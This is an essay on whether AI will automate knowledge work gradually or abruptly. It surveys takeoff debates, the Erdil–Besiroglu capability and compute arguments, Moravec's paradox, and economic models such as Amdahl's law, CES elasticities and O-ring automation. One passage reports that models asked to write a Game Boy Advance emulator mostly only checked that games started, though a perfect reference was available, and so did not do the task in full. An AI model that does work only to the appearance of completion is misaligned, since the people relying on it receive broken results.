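# Will AI automate knowledge work gradually or abruptly?

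## What gradual and abrupt automation mean

Knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information, and people can do most of it at a computer. Examples include software development, accounting, translation and most office administration. It makes up a large part of what rich economies pay for. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, puts jobs that people can do from home at 46% of US wages and estimates that such work earns roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. AI systems now do a growing share of knowledge work, and researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about how automation of the rest will proceed. Some expect AI to automate it over decades, one kind of task after another. Others expect AI to take over most of it within a few years, because the models keep improving at all kinds of tasks or because AI will soon do the research that improves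 AI.

Automation is gradual when the share of work that AI does rises in steps small enough for workers, firms and governments to see each one and respond before the next. It is abrupt when most of the rise happens within a year or two at most, or when AI goes from useless to good enough at some kind of work with little in between. Software development is the usual test case. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) observe in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI capabilities are furthest along in this profession and that its members adopted the tools exceptionally fast.

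### One engineer's week

Imagine a software engineer at a bookkeeping software company whose customers want to import their bank statements. She spends Monday with a product manager and two customers, deciding which file formats to support and what the program should do when the same payment appears twice. On Tuesday and Wednesday she writes the code. On Thursday she tests it, answers a colleague's review, and traces a wrong total to a time zone rule that another team wrote years ago. On Friday she releases the feature, and when a customer's accounts don't balance over the weekend, the company calls her.

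A task is one unit of work with a result, such as reading a certain file format correctly or finding out why a total is wrong. Her job is a bundle of such tasks, connected by context, judgement and responsibility. She knows which repair to choose for the time-zone fault because she was in the room on Monday. Writing code is often a smaller part of the job than outsiders suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a summary of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. They describe the rest of the job as deciding what to build and delivering something that the team will answer for.

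An AI assists her if it drafts the import code and she corrects it, and automates the task if its code goes out to customers without anyone needing to change it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Experienced workers scored AI output from 1 to 9, where 4 to 6 meant useful after editing and 7 or more meant usable as delivered. Even a score of 9 applies only to a single task and doesn't indicate who chose it or who is responsible for the result.

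Automating a task completely does not necessarily shrink the job around it. Compilers, which translate human-written code into the instructions a processor runs, took over nearly all the writing of machine code decades ago. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that this came nowhere near eliminating software engineers. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI writes most of its code and still need its engineers for their other work.

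People disagree about how much more there is to a job than its individual tasks. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so he has no commercial reason to play down that prospect. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that AI would probably manage to book a flight by the end of that year, and that this would matter little because booking is a small part even of a travel agent's job. Patel answered that the other things people do on a computer are made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything people do in the world is likewise made up of simple bodily movements, and that the hard part is putting them together.

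Combining tasks takes capabilities, which are general abilities that many tasks need, such as keeping a long plan coherent or using a computer reliably. Erdil and Besiroglu consider how many of these capabilities are still missing and use that number to estimate a date for the drop-in remote worker, an AI that can replace a person in any job done entirely at a computer.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

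Suppose a model released tomorrow could do everything in the engineer's week. Her employer would still have to buy it, connect it to the code and the customer records, and decide whether to trust it with a software release before the company's output or payroll could change. Model capabilities, firms' use of models, and the effects on output and employment can each change gradually or abruptly, and they need not change together.

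Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households diffusion. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide a technology's path into four stages: methods, such as large language models; products built on them, such as AI code editors; early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI; and adaptation, such as software that fits itself closely to each person. Each stage can move at its own pace. AI coding assistants reached widespread use among developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

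Even in a firm that has bought AI, use can lag far behind access. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reviews research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which found that a firm gets value from a new tool only after it experiments, invests further and changes how it organises work. A survey that only records whether firms use AI would count a company with licences for all forty of its engineers as an adopter, even if only three of them used the tool every day.

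An abrupt gain in capability can have a gradual effect on jobs. A new model might be much more capable than the last, and employers might respond by not replacing workers who leave, which takes years to show in the statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that AI affected employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals.

Employment can also fall abruptly while AI models improve steadily on tests. Suppose the share of bank statements that an AI imports correctly rises steadily from 90% to 99.9% over three years. For most of that time, the company needs someone to check every import, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Towards the end, the checking is no longer worth a salary, and a job that looked safe for three years disappears in one budget round.

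### Date and speed

The date of automation is the year AI reaches a stated milestone. Its speed is how long AI takes to get from an earlier milestone to a later one. Forecasters can agree on one and disagree on the other, and both depend on which milestones they choose. When Patel asked when a drop-in remote worker would arrive, Besiroglu first asked whether he meant an AI that does most remote work or literally all of it.

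Researchers measure speed in different ways. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100%. This measures what AI is capable of, whether or not firms have used it to automate the tasks. AI Impacts, a research group, records two other definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

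A "slow" takeoff by Christiano's test would still be the fastest economic growth in history by a wide margin. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy has lately grown by around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Davidson estimated that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The same post compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski safely.

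Erdil and Besiroglu expect full automation of remote work to come late. Erdil told Patel that he expected an AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Erdil still put the chance of this happening within ten years at around 30%. Both, however, foresee explosive economic growth once AI has automated work broadly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automation to come soon and abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves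 AI and progress accelerates rapidly. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), coding is fully automated and superintelligence follows within a year.

Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, expect change to come soon and gradually. They project that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based work tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They expect success rates to rise on short and long tasks together, instead of jumping in one group of tasks after another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects whatever the models can do, because firms, laws and habits change slowly. They decline to name a year for the transformation. When people from the AI 2027 side ask them what 2027 will look like, they reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it will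 look pretty much like 2025.

Some of these positions are compatible. The MIT projection for 2030 concerns single tasks that workers described in writing, and Erdil's 2045 date concerns the last remote job, so both could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept the MIT projection, since it is about capability and their claim is about effects. They disagree more fundamentally with the AI Futures Project. They maintain that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in the work of building and deploying them, and that an AI can't remove those limits by improving its own technical design. If AI research can speed itself up inside a few companies, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt, then much of their argument no longer applies to how fast capabilities improve, though it may still apply to how fast employment changes.

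When powerful AI arrives and how fast it takes off may also affect each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on the strategy of AI companies, argues that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if powerful AI comes early than if it comes late.

### The dispute from 2008 to 2019

The terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" come from an older argument about AI in general. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky held that an AI above a certain level could redesign itself, that each new version would be better at redesigning than the last, and that the process would quickly approach the limits of the hardware. He thought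 it might take a week but added that his argument would also hold if it took two years.

Hanson answered with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its own tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced a working hypertext system and first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968. But it was at most modestly productive with its own inventions, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

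Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement rested on different views of what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly deep insights, which a small team might find. Hanson thought nobody had shown how much of a mind is architecture and how much is accumulated content. He accepted that change could be sudden, and counted three events (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) after which the world economy grew a hundred or more times faster than before. But the first farmers and the first industrialists did not take over the world, because others copied them and traded with them. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed as much about where the change would happen as about how fast. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson granted that Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and deserved some people's full attention.

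Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but progress in machine learning made that idea outdated. Christiano then took up the gradualist case, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make, so somebody makes it first, and that an AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world. A slower takeoff therefore brings large effects sooner, because the years of upheaval come before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. By November 2026, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was predicting very rapid progress very soon.

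Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, which treats AI research as a set of tasks that developers can automate one after another. This would produce a growing range of separate services, some of which help build better services, while people still choose what each is for. Progress could speed up a great deal without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler's model resembles the current argument over software, in which engineers hand over their work piece by piece and some of that work goes into building the next AI.

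As of December 2026, AI agents, which plan and act on a computer over many steps, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that the best public models complete half of its harder tasks with checkable answers when the tasks would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, is about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

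## The argument that many separate capabilities are needed

Erdil and Besiroglu's late dates for the full automation of remote work rest partly on how often AI has gained big new capabilities. In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu counted about three since AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current run of progress in deep learning. From 2015 to 2020, AI systems learned to win at difficult games such as Go and Dota. Large language models then brought sophisticated language, and after that came abstract reasoning, including coding and perhaps mathematics. That is roughly one big capability every three years.

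Besiroglu also estimated how much computing power each capability required. Over the same period, developers increased the compute used in the largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude, so each capability took about three, a thousandfold increase. He suggested that remote work might still require coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and full multimodal understanding, the ability to handle images, sound and video as a person does. At the same rate, these would take nine more orders of magnitude. Based on limits on energy and chip production, he thought compute could grow by perhaps three or four more before AI absorbed a sizeable share of world output.

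Affordable compute is therefore enough for about one more capability. Training compute had been growing by roughly three-quarters of an order of magnitude a year, and at that pace the remaining three or four orders of magnitude would be used up around 2030. After that, training budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy and better chips allow, and each remaining capability takes much longer than three years. The compute limit thus delays the arrival of all three capabilities beyond 2034, the date implied by three years for each.

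Three past events are very little to extrapolate from, and the number of capabilities still missing depends on how finely one divides them. Gu, Jain and colleagues' *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) listed nine challenges for software engineering alone, each affecting several kinds of task. They also rated tasks by how much of the codebase a change touches, how hard the logic is and how much a human intervenes, and wanted AI to do well on all three. Moving a program to a new version of its language can be easy line by line and still take a year, as one team found when it went from Scala 2 to Scala 3. There is no agreed way to tell whether that requires one missing capability or five.

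A month before the interview, Erdil had himself warned against forecasting from what AI can already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprinted a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table included none of the abilities that stood out nine years later, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil preferred to reason from the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can do the work. He assumed that the compute needed to find such an algorithm was equally likely to fall in any of the roughly fifteen orders of magnitude between what developers had already used and an upper limit on what evolution used. He expected developers to use three orders of magnitude more by 2030, which gives a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding one by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then added that trade-offs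 he had left out should raise it again.

### Moravec's paradox

The count doesn't explain why the remaining capabilities should be as hard as the earlier ones, so Erdil and Besiroglu rely on Moravec's paradox. This is the observation that computers do well at things people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as seeing and walking. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in 1988 and explained it by evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels difficult because humans are still bad at it.

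Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the explanation more exact. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would hold roughly 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify what a brain knows, but it could specify a very good way of learning. Current AI systems use at least as much compute as a brain and far more data, yet they still do worse at many tasks. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for those tasks, and that these are the tasks that are both ancient and important for survival. His rule of thumb is that the further the best people outperform the typical person after equal training, the less evolution has optimized the skill and the sooner AI should take it over. He therefore expected AI to automate mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering and much digital art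 early, and plumbing, surgery and car repair late.

The paradox's implications for office work are less clear. Patel pointed out that animals can't book flights either. If long-range planning separates people from other animals, it is a recent skill, and AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals and have many of the capabilities a worker needs. In his view, humans surpassed other animals because language and culture gave each person much better material to learn from. The two men drew opposite forecasts from the same principle because nobody knows how long ago skills like keeping a project on course evolved.

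AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects the paradox itself. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and the pattern may come from which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either group, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and those will look like a paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until deep learning solved much of it within a couple of years around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. Anyone relying on the paradox in 2011 would have expected a long wait, so I don't think this episode supports it.

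Erdil also uses the paradox in a second argument for his date. His case for multi-decade timelines notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agentic work such as researching a question on the web. If the advantage keeps shrinking, AI doing the last remote tasks may need as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. Erdil puts a human brain at about 10^15 operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equalled about four million brains. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains in roughly twenty years. This is a demanding standard, since most people don't work remotely and chips can run around the clock. Erdil also concedes that companies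 would use scarce AI workers to replace the most productive people first.

### Why software engineering may go first and last

In their essay for Mechanize, Erdil and colleagues predict that software engineering will be among the first white-collar jobs AI starts to automate and among the last it finishes automating. Coding comes early because the internet is full of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. But they expect engineers to keep doing the rest of the job, as they did after compilers took over writing machine code.

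The work that remains includes deciding what a program should do, planning features and coordinating with other teams. Engineers might later move into product management or run software companies. An AI that could take over all of this could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, so Erdil and colleagues expect the last software engineers to leave the occupation only when the drop-in remote worker arrives. For the engineer at the bookkeeping company, AI would take over Tuesday's and Wednesday's work long before Monday's meeting with the customers.

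Steve Newman, one of the three programmers who built what became Google Docs, describes the late part of the work from experience in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. The first version took the three about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. His next start-up, Scalyr, took roughly 100 person-years to build a system that searched huge volumes of log data across thousands of servers. Fixing faults one at a time would never have kept it running, so he had to review a month of failures and find one change that would remove a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the team spent months working out a new strategy, then years rebuilding the software around it.

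Newman says that his 2005 self could not have done this. Finishing a small part of a large project also teaches an engineer something about the rest of it, and twenty such lessons may make her rethink the whole design. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody learns those lessons. He therefore disputes that an AI able to manage a one-month project could manage one of any size by applying the same skills repeatedly.

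He also estimated when models would be able to do tasks that take 100 person-years. In 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person about two hours, so reaching 100 person-years would take about 16 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would get there in 2035, then need a few more years to go from succeeding half the time to full competence. At four months per doubling, the date would be in the early 2030s. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November 2026 comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, but it fits the faster pace. About 13 doublings remain from there, which at four months each would take until early 2031.

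Size alone has turned out to be less of an obstacle than Newman expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of that year AIs will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work doesn't require many new ideas. A reader who replied on the Alignment Forum thought the AIs did well on the very longest tasks mainly because the work was easy to divide and delegate, and expected worse results on anything that would be hard to hand to a giant team of people who knew little about the project. This supports Newman's view that the connections between tasks are the hard part, but it weakens his use of person-years to predict when the profession will end, because a project's size may not show how easily it can be divided into separate tasks.

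### Capabilities that arrive in sequence, in parallel or together

In a simple model, the timeline depends heavily on whether the missing capabilities must be developed one after another. Suppose four are missing: the three that Besiroglu named, plus reliability, which Erdil and colleagues add in their essay. If each takes three years and work on one can't start until the previous one is finished, the last arrives after 12 years.

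Suppose that researchers pursue all four at once and that each has an exponential waiting time with a mean of three years. A capability that is still missing then has the same chance of arriving in the next month, however long people have already waited. Because any of the four could arrive first, the average wait for the first is only nine months. On average, the second takes another year, the third another year and a half, and the last another three years. The total is 3 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 6.25 years.

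| How the capabilities arrive | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, three years each | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| In parallel, mean of three years each | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| In parallel, mean of 12 years each | 3 | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| All together, from one cause with a mean of three years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Average number of years until each capability arrives.*

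Automation may not come early even if the capabilities are developed in parallel. Besiroglu's rate of one capability every three years describes a whole field that was already working on many problems at once. If four capabilities are now in progress and the first still takes three years to appear, each must have a mean wait of 12 years, and the last would arrive after about 25 years, in 2050, five years later than Erdil's date. The number of capabilities also matters much less in parallel. If each has a mean wait of three years, going from four capabilities to nine, the number of challenges that Gu and colleagues listed, raises the sequential total from 12 years to 27, but the parallel total only from 6.25 years to about 8.5.

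Whether automation is gradual depends on which tasks need which capabilities. If every task needs all four, AI automates nothing until the last one arrives, and then it can abruptly automate everything. People would see years of impressive AI progress with almost no reduction in the amount of work that needed a person until then. If each task needs only one capability, and the tasks divide equally among the four, automation rises in steps of 25 percentage points. If tasks are spread evenly over all 15 possible combinations of one or more capabilities, the automated share rises to 7%, 20%, 47% and then 100% as the capabilities arrive, so more than half of the automation comes with the last one.

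The argument is therefore better evidence that automation will be delayed than that it will be gradual. The more firmly one believes that real jobs need many abilities at once, as Erdil does about travel agents, the more reason one has to expect abrupt automation. In his essay on current capabilities, Erdil himself expects many abilities to emerge suddenly over the next decade, and he thinks people who extrapolate from present systems will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

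Real capabilities improve gradually, which makes the jump less sharp but doesn't remove it. If a task needs all four capabilities and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 6% of the time. At 80% for each, it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 81% of the time. Steady improvement in each capability therefore produces a long period of failure and then a fairly quick rise in success. Employers may still respond slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities cross some threshold.

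Erdil and colleagues give reasons to expect the missing abilities to arrive at roughly the same time. They attribute all of the gaps to a shortage of realistic environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. In 2025 these environments were crude. Most gave a model no way to work with more than two others at once. Graders could check whether code passed its tests, but they couldn't easily judge whether it would be easy to maintain or whether a customer with only a vague request would like it. They compare this to training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in digital form in 1980, where no amount of compute would have made up for the missing data. With richer environments, they expect general agency to emerge much as general language ability emerged from internet text.

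If they are right, the date depends less on the number of capabilities needed than on how long the shared problem takes to solve, which could be three years or 12. Progress could also be smooth, if each new batch of environments made models slightly better at everything. Mechanize builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*, doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. If he is right, the method might improve all four capabilities in coding but leave them weak in event planning.

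### The "unhobbling" reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects powerful AI soon, thinks the models already have most of the intelligence they need and that developers are holding it back. He calls removing these restraints "unhobbling". Patel argued to Erdil and Besiroglu that developers had trained the models mostly on text, given them little experience of email or office chat, and asked them to do a job after a few minutes of explanation. He said a new employee would also do badly under those conditions, and that fixing them should be much easier than inventing a new kind of intelligence.

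Patel's best evidence was how little compute the previous fixes had needed. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more compute, and training models to reason also took a small fraction of the total. This is a serious problem for the rule that each capability requires three orders of magnitude more compute, because agency might need little extra compute too.

Besiroglu answered that the last step looks simple only because of everything it builds on. Building a reasoning model in 2015 would have required tens of thousands of processors, trillions of words of training data, and ways to make the model fast enough to train through practice and to be useful. He expected that people would eventually see agency as simple too, after years of work on the things that made it possible. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from scratch, had also looked like the start of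 something general. Researchers then tried the approach on mathematics, and it didn't work well.

Patel replied that in 2015 there was nothing to build on, whereas now there is a base model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. Besiroglu's history shows that a final step requiring few resources can depend on earlier steps that required many, but it doesn't show how many of those earlier steps remain, which is where the two sides differ. If most are already done, the average resources needed for past capabilities are a poor guide to what the next one will need.

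Later evidence went against the easiest version of unhobbling. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timelines, because he had thought skills might spread from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. By January 2026, however, many people thought newer agents such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork were closing the gap. Agency did not improve automatically with reasoning, but it started improving in much less than another three years.

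### How the 2025 tests have turned out

Erdil and Besiroglu named several developments that would or wouldn't change their minds. Erdil expected AI to book flights by the end of 2025 and said in advance that this would mean little. By late 2026, companies were selling consumer agents that browse the web and make purchases through a user's own accounts, which is most of the work of booking a flight. He was about right on the date, but the result is weak evidence for either side.

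Revenue was a tougher test. Besiroglu told Patel that he would update "quite a lot" if OpenAI earned $500 billion, but not much if it earned $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40% chance. Erdil remarked that people pay trillions for oil. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the entire AI industry earned in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Even starting from $30 billion, the industry would have had to grow more than fivefold a year to reach $500 billion by the end of 2026, so OpenAI alone has almost certainly not met the test.

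One of Besiroglu's tests was whether a model could download a video game it had never encountered, with no guides to it in the training data, and play it to the end. At the time, Anthropic's Claude was playing Pokémon Red in public. Erdil observed that Claude could probably explain how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, yet it had been stuck there for 48 hours.

This test still seems to be open, and Mechanize's own work suggests that the weakness remains. In 2026 the company gave models 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that runs the Nintendo console's games on other machines. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* explains that the models could compare their work with a perfect emulator at any time. Most only checked that a game started up. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 sometimes pressed a button to get past the menu, but no model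 played the games. The emulators usually started games well but broke down once someone played them. The engineers found the same gap between what a model can do and what it tries to do, although the task here was to write software, not to finish a new game.

Other experiments test messy office work more directly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes AI managers running a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a small example from a researcher who tried AI on their own job. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for an economic model. The interface worked, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The researcher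 gave AI a 10% chance of getting this right on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027.

Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu appears to have published a new date for full automation. In the Mechanize discussion, Erdil, now the company's chief technology officer, said that models now followed detailed instructions well enough that the software tests of a year earlier no longer challenged them. He still thought they did badly when a new system failed in a new way. His example was a password box that crashes when a user accidentally pastes in an entire document. He said a model will protect against this if many programmers have already met the problem and solved it in a standard way, but won't anticipate the problem on its own.

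## Economic models of bottlenecks

An AI that lacks some of the capabilities a job needs can still do part of the job very quickly and leave the rest to a person. Economists have several models of how much more people produce when AI does part of a job. The simplest comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. If a share *s* of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, and the part that stays slow is the bottleneck.

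If AI makes 30% of an engineer's work instantaneous, she can finish 1.43 times as many features in a year (1/0.7). At 90% she can finish 10 times as many, and at 99%, 100 times as many. If the share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, she is twice as productive after five years, five times as productive after eight, and ten times as productive after nine. In the tenth year, the share reaches 100% and her time no longer limits output. Steady automation thus produces small gains for a long time and then very large ones.

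Amdahl's law also explains why a much better coding model may have little effect on productivity. Doing 30% of an engineer's work ten times faster makes the engineer 1.37 times as productive, and doing it instantly raises that only to 1.43. If coding takes 9% to 61% of developers' time, as in the studies Narayanan and Kapoor cite, instantaneous coding would make developers only 1.1 to 2.6 times as productive.

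### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks. Firms usually have some choice, and economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The standard formula keeps σ constant:

Y = (Σ αᵢ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task *i*, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can make up for having none of another. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

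Suppose a firm has two equally important tasks, and AI lets it do 100 times as much of the first while the second stays the same. If the tasks are writing code and deciding what the code should do, the elasticity of substitution σ might be 0.5. Output then rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98 times its old level, and even unlimited code could not more than double it. If the tasks are answering customers by chat and answering them by phone, σ might be 2. Output then rises to (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √1)², or about 30 times its old level, and would keep rising without limit as the firm handled more chats.

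In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti derive how much output rises when machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 this is the same as Amdahl's law, which assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that time freed by automation goes to the remaining work. The formula instead assumes some substitution between tasks and no reallocation of workers.

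| Elasticity of substitution | 30% automated | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Factor by which output rises when machines do a given share of the work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantity.*

### Jobs in which every task has to go right

The economist Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory in 1993, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of a job's separate tasks multiply, as an AI's success rates do when a task needs several capabilities at once. Someone who does each of 20 tasks correctly 99% of the time still gets the whole job wrong almost one time in five.

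*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks and does each task better the more time she spends on it. Her firm can rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality. Suppose she has five tasks and does each at a quality of 1. If a machine takes one, she has 25% more time for each of the other four and does them at a quality of 1.25. Output is then 1.25⁴, or about 2.44, times the machine's quality. Ignoring the rent, the firm gains if the machine's quality is above about 0.41, which is less than half of hers. Gans and Goldfarb call the improvement in her remaining tasks the focus effect, and it can raise her pay.

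Firms can automate work in jumps even when machines improve gradually. Suppose a machine that does one task costs 1.2 times the value of a worker's original total output. One machine alone pays for itself only when its quality reaches 90% of the worker's, but two together pay for themselves at 86%, because each makes the other more valuable. The firm therefore automates nothing until machines reach 86%, and then automates two tasks at once.

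A worker's last tasks are the hardest to automate. If machines do four of her five tasks, she spends all her time on the fifth and does it five times as well as before. Replacing her with a machine that only matched her original quality would then cut output by four-fifths. But the firm pays her full salary until the fifth task is automated, so it has a strong reason to automate it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task, which is worth much more to a firm if it removes the last human task than if 19 others remain.

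A reader of Imas's post concluded that O-ring jobs would disappear abruptly, with workers becoming "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The reader expected firms to wait until AI could do nearly every task, then automate the last one and replace the worker.

The prediction of gradual change depends on people being able to turn extra time into better work. That is plausible for an engineer deciding what customers need, but less so for someone checking invoices, since extra time can't improve an invoice that is already correct. There is better evidence that jobs contain many tasks than that the qualities of those tasks multiply. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 job-specific tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. One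 category took up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit a whole economy's output in this way "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite example, that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

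In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to machines when they become cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they gradually take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find elasticities of 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers complement other inputs. But this evidence all comes from machines that could do some tasks and not others, so it is weak evidence about machines that could do nearly all of them.

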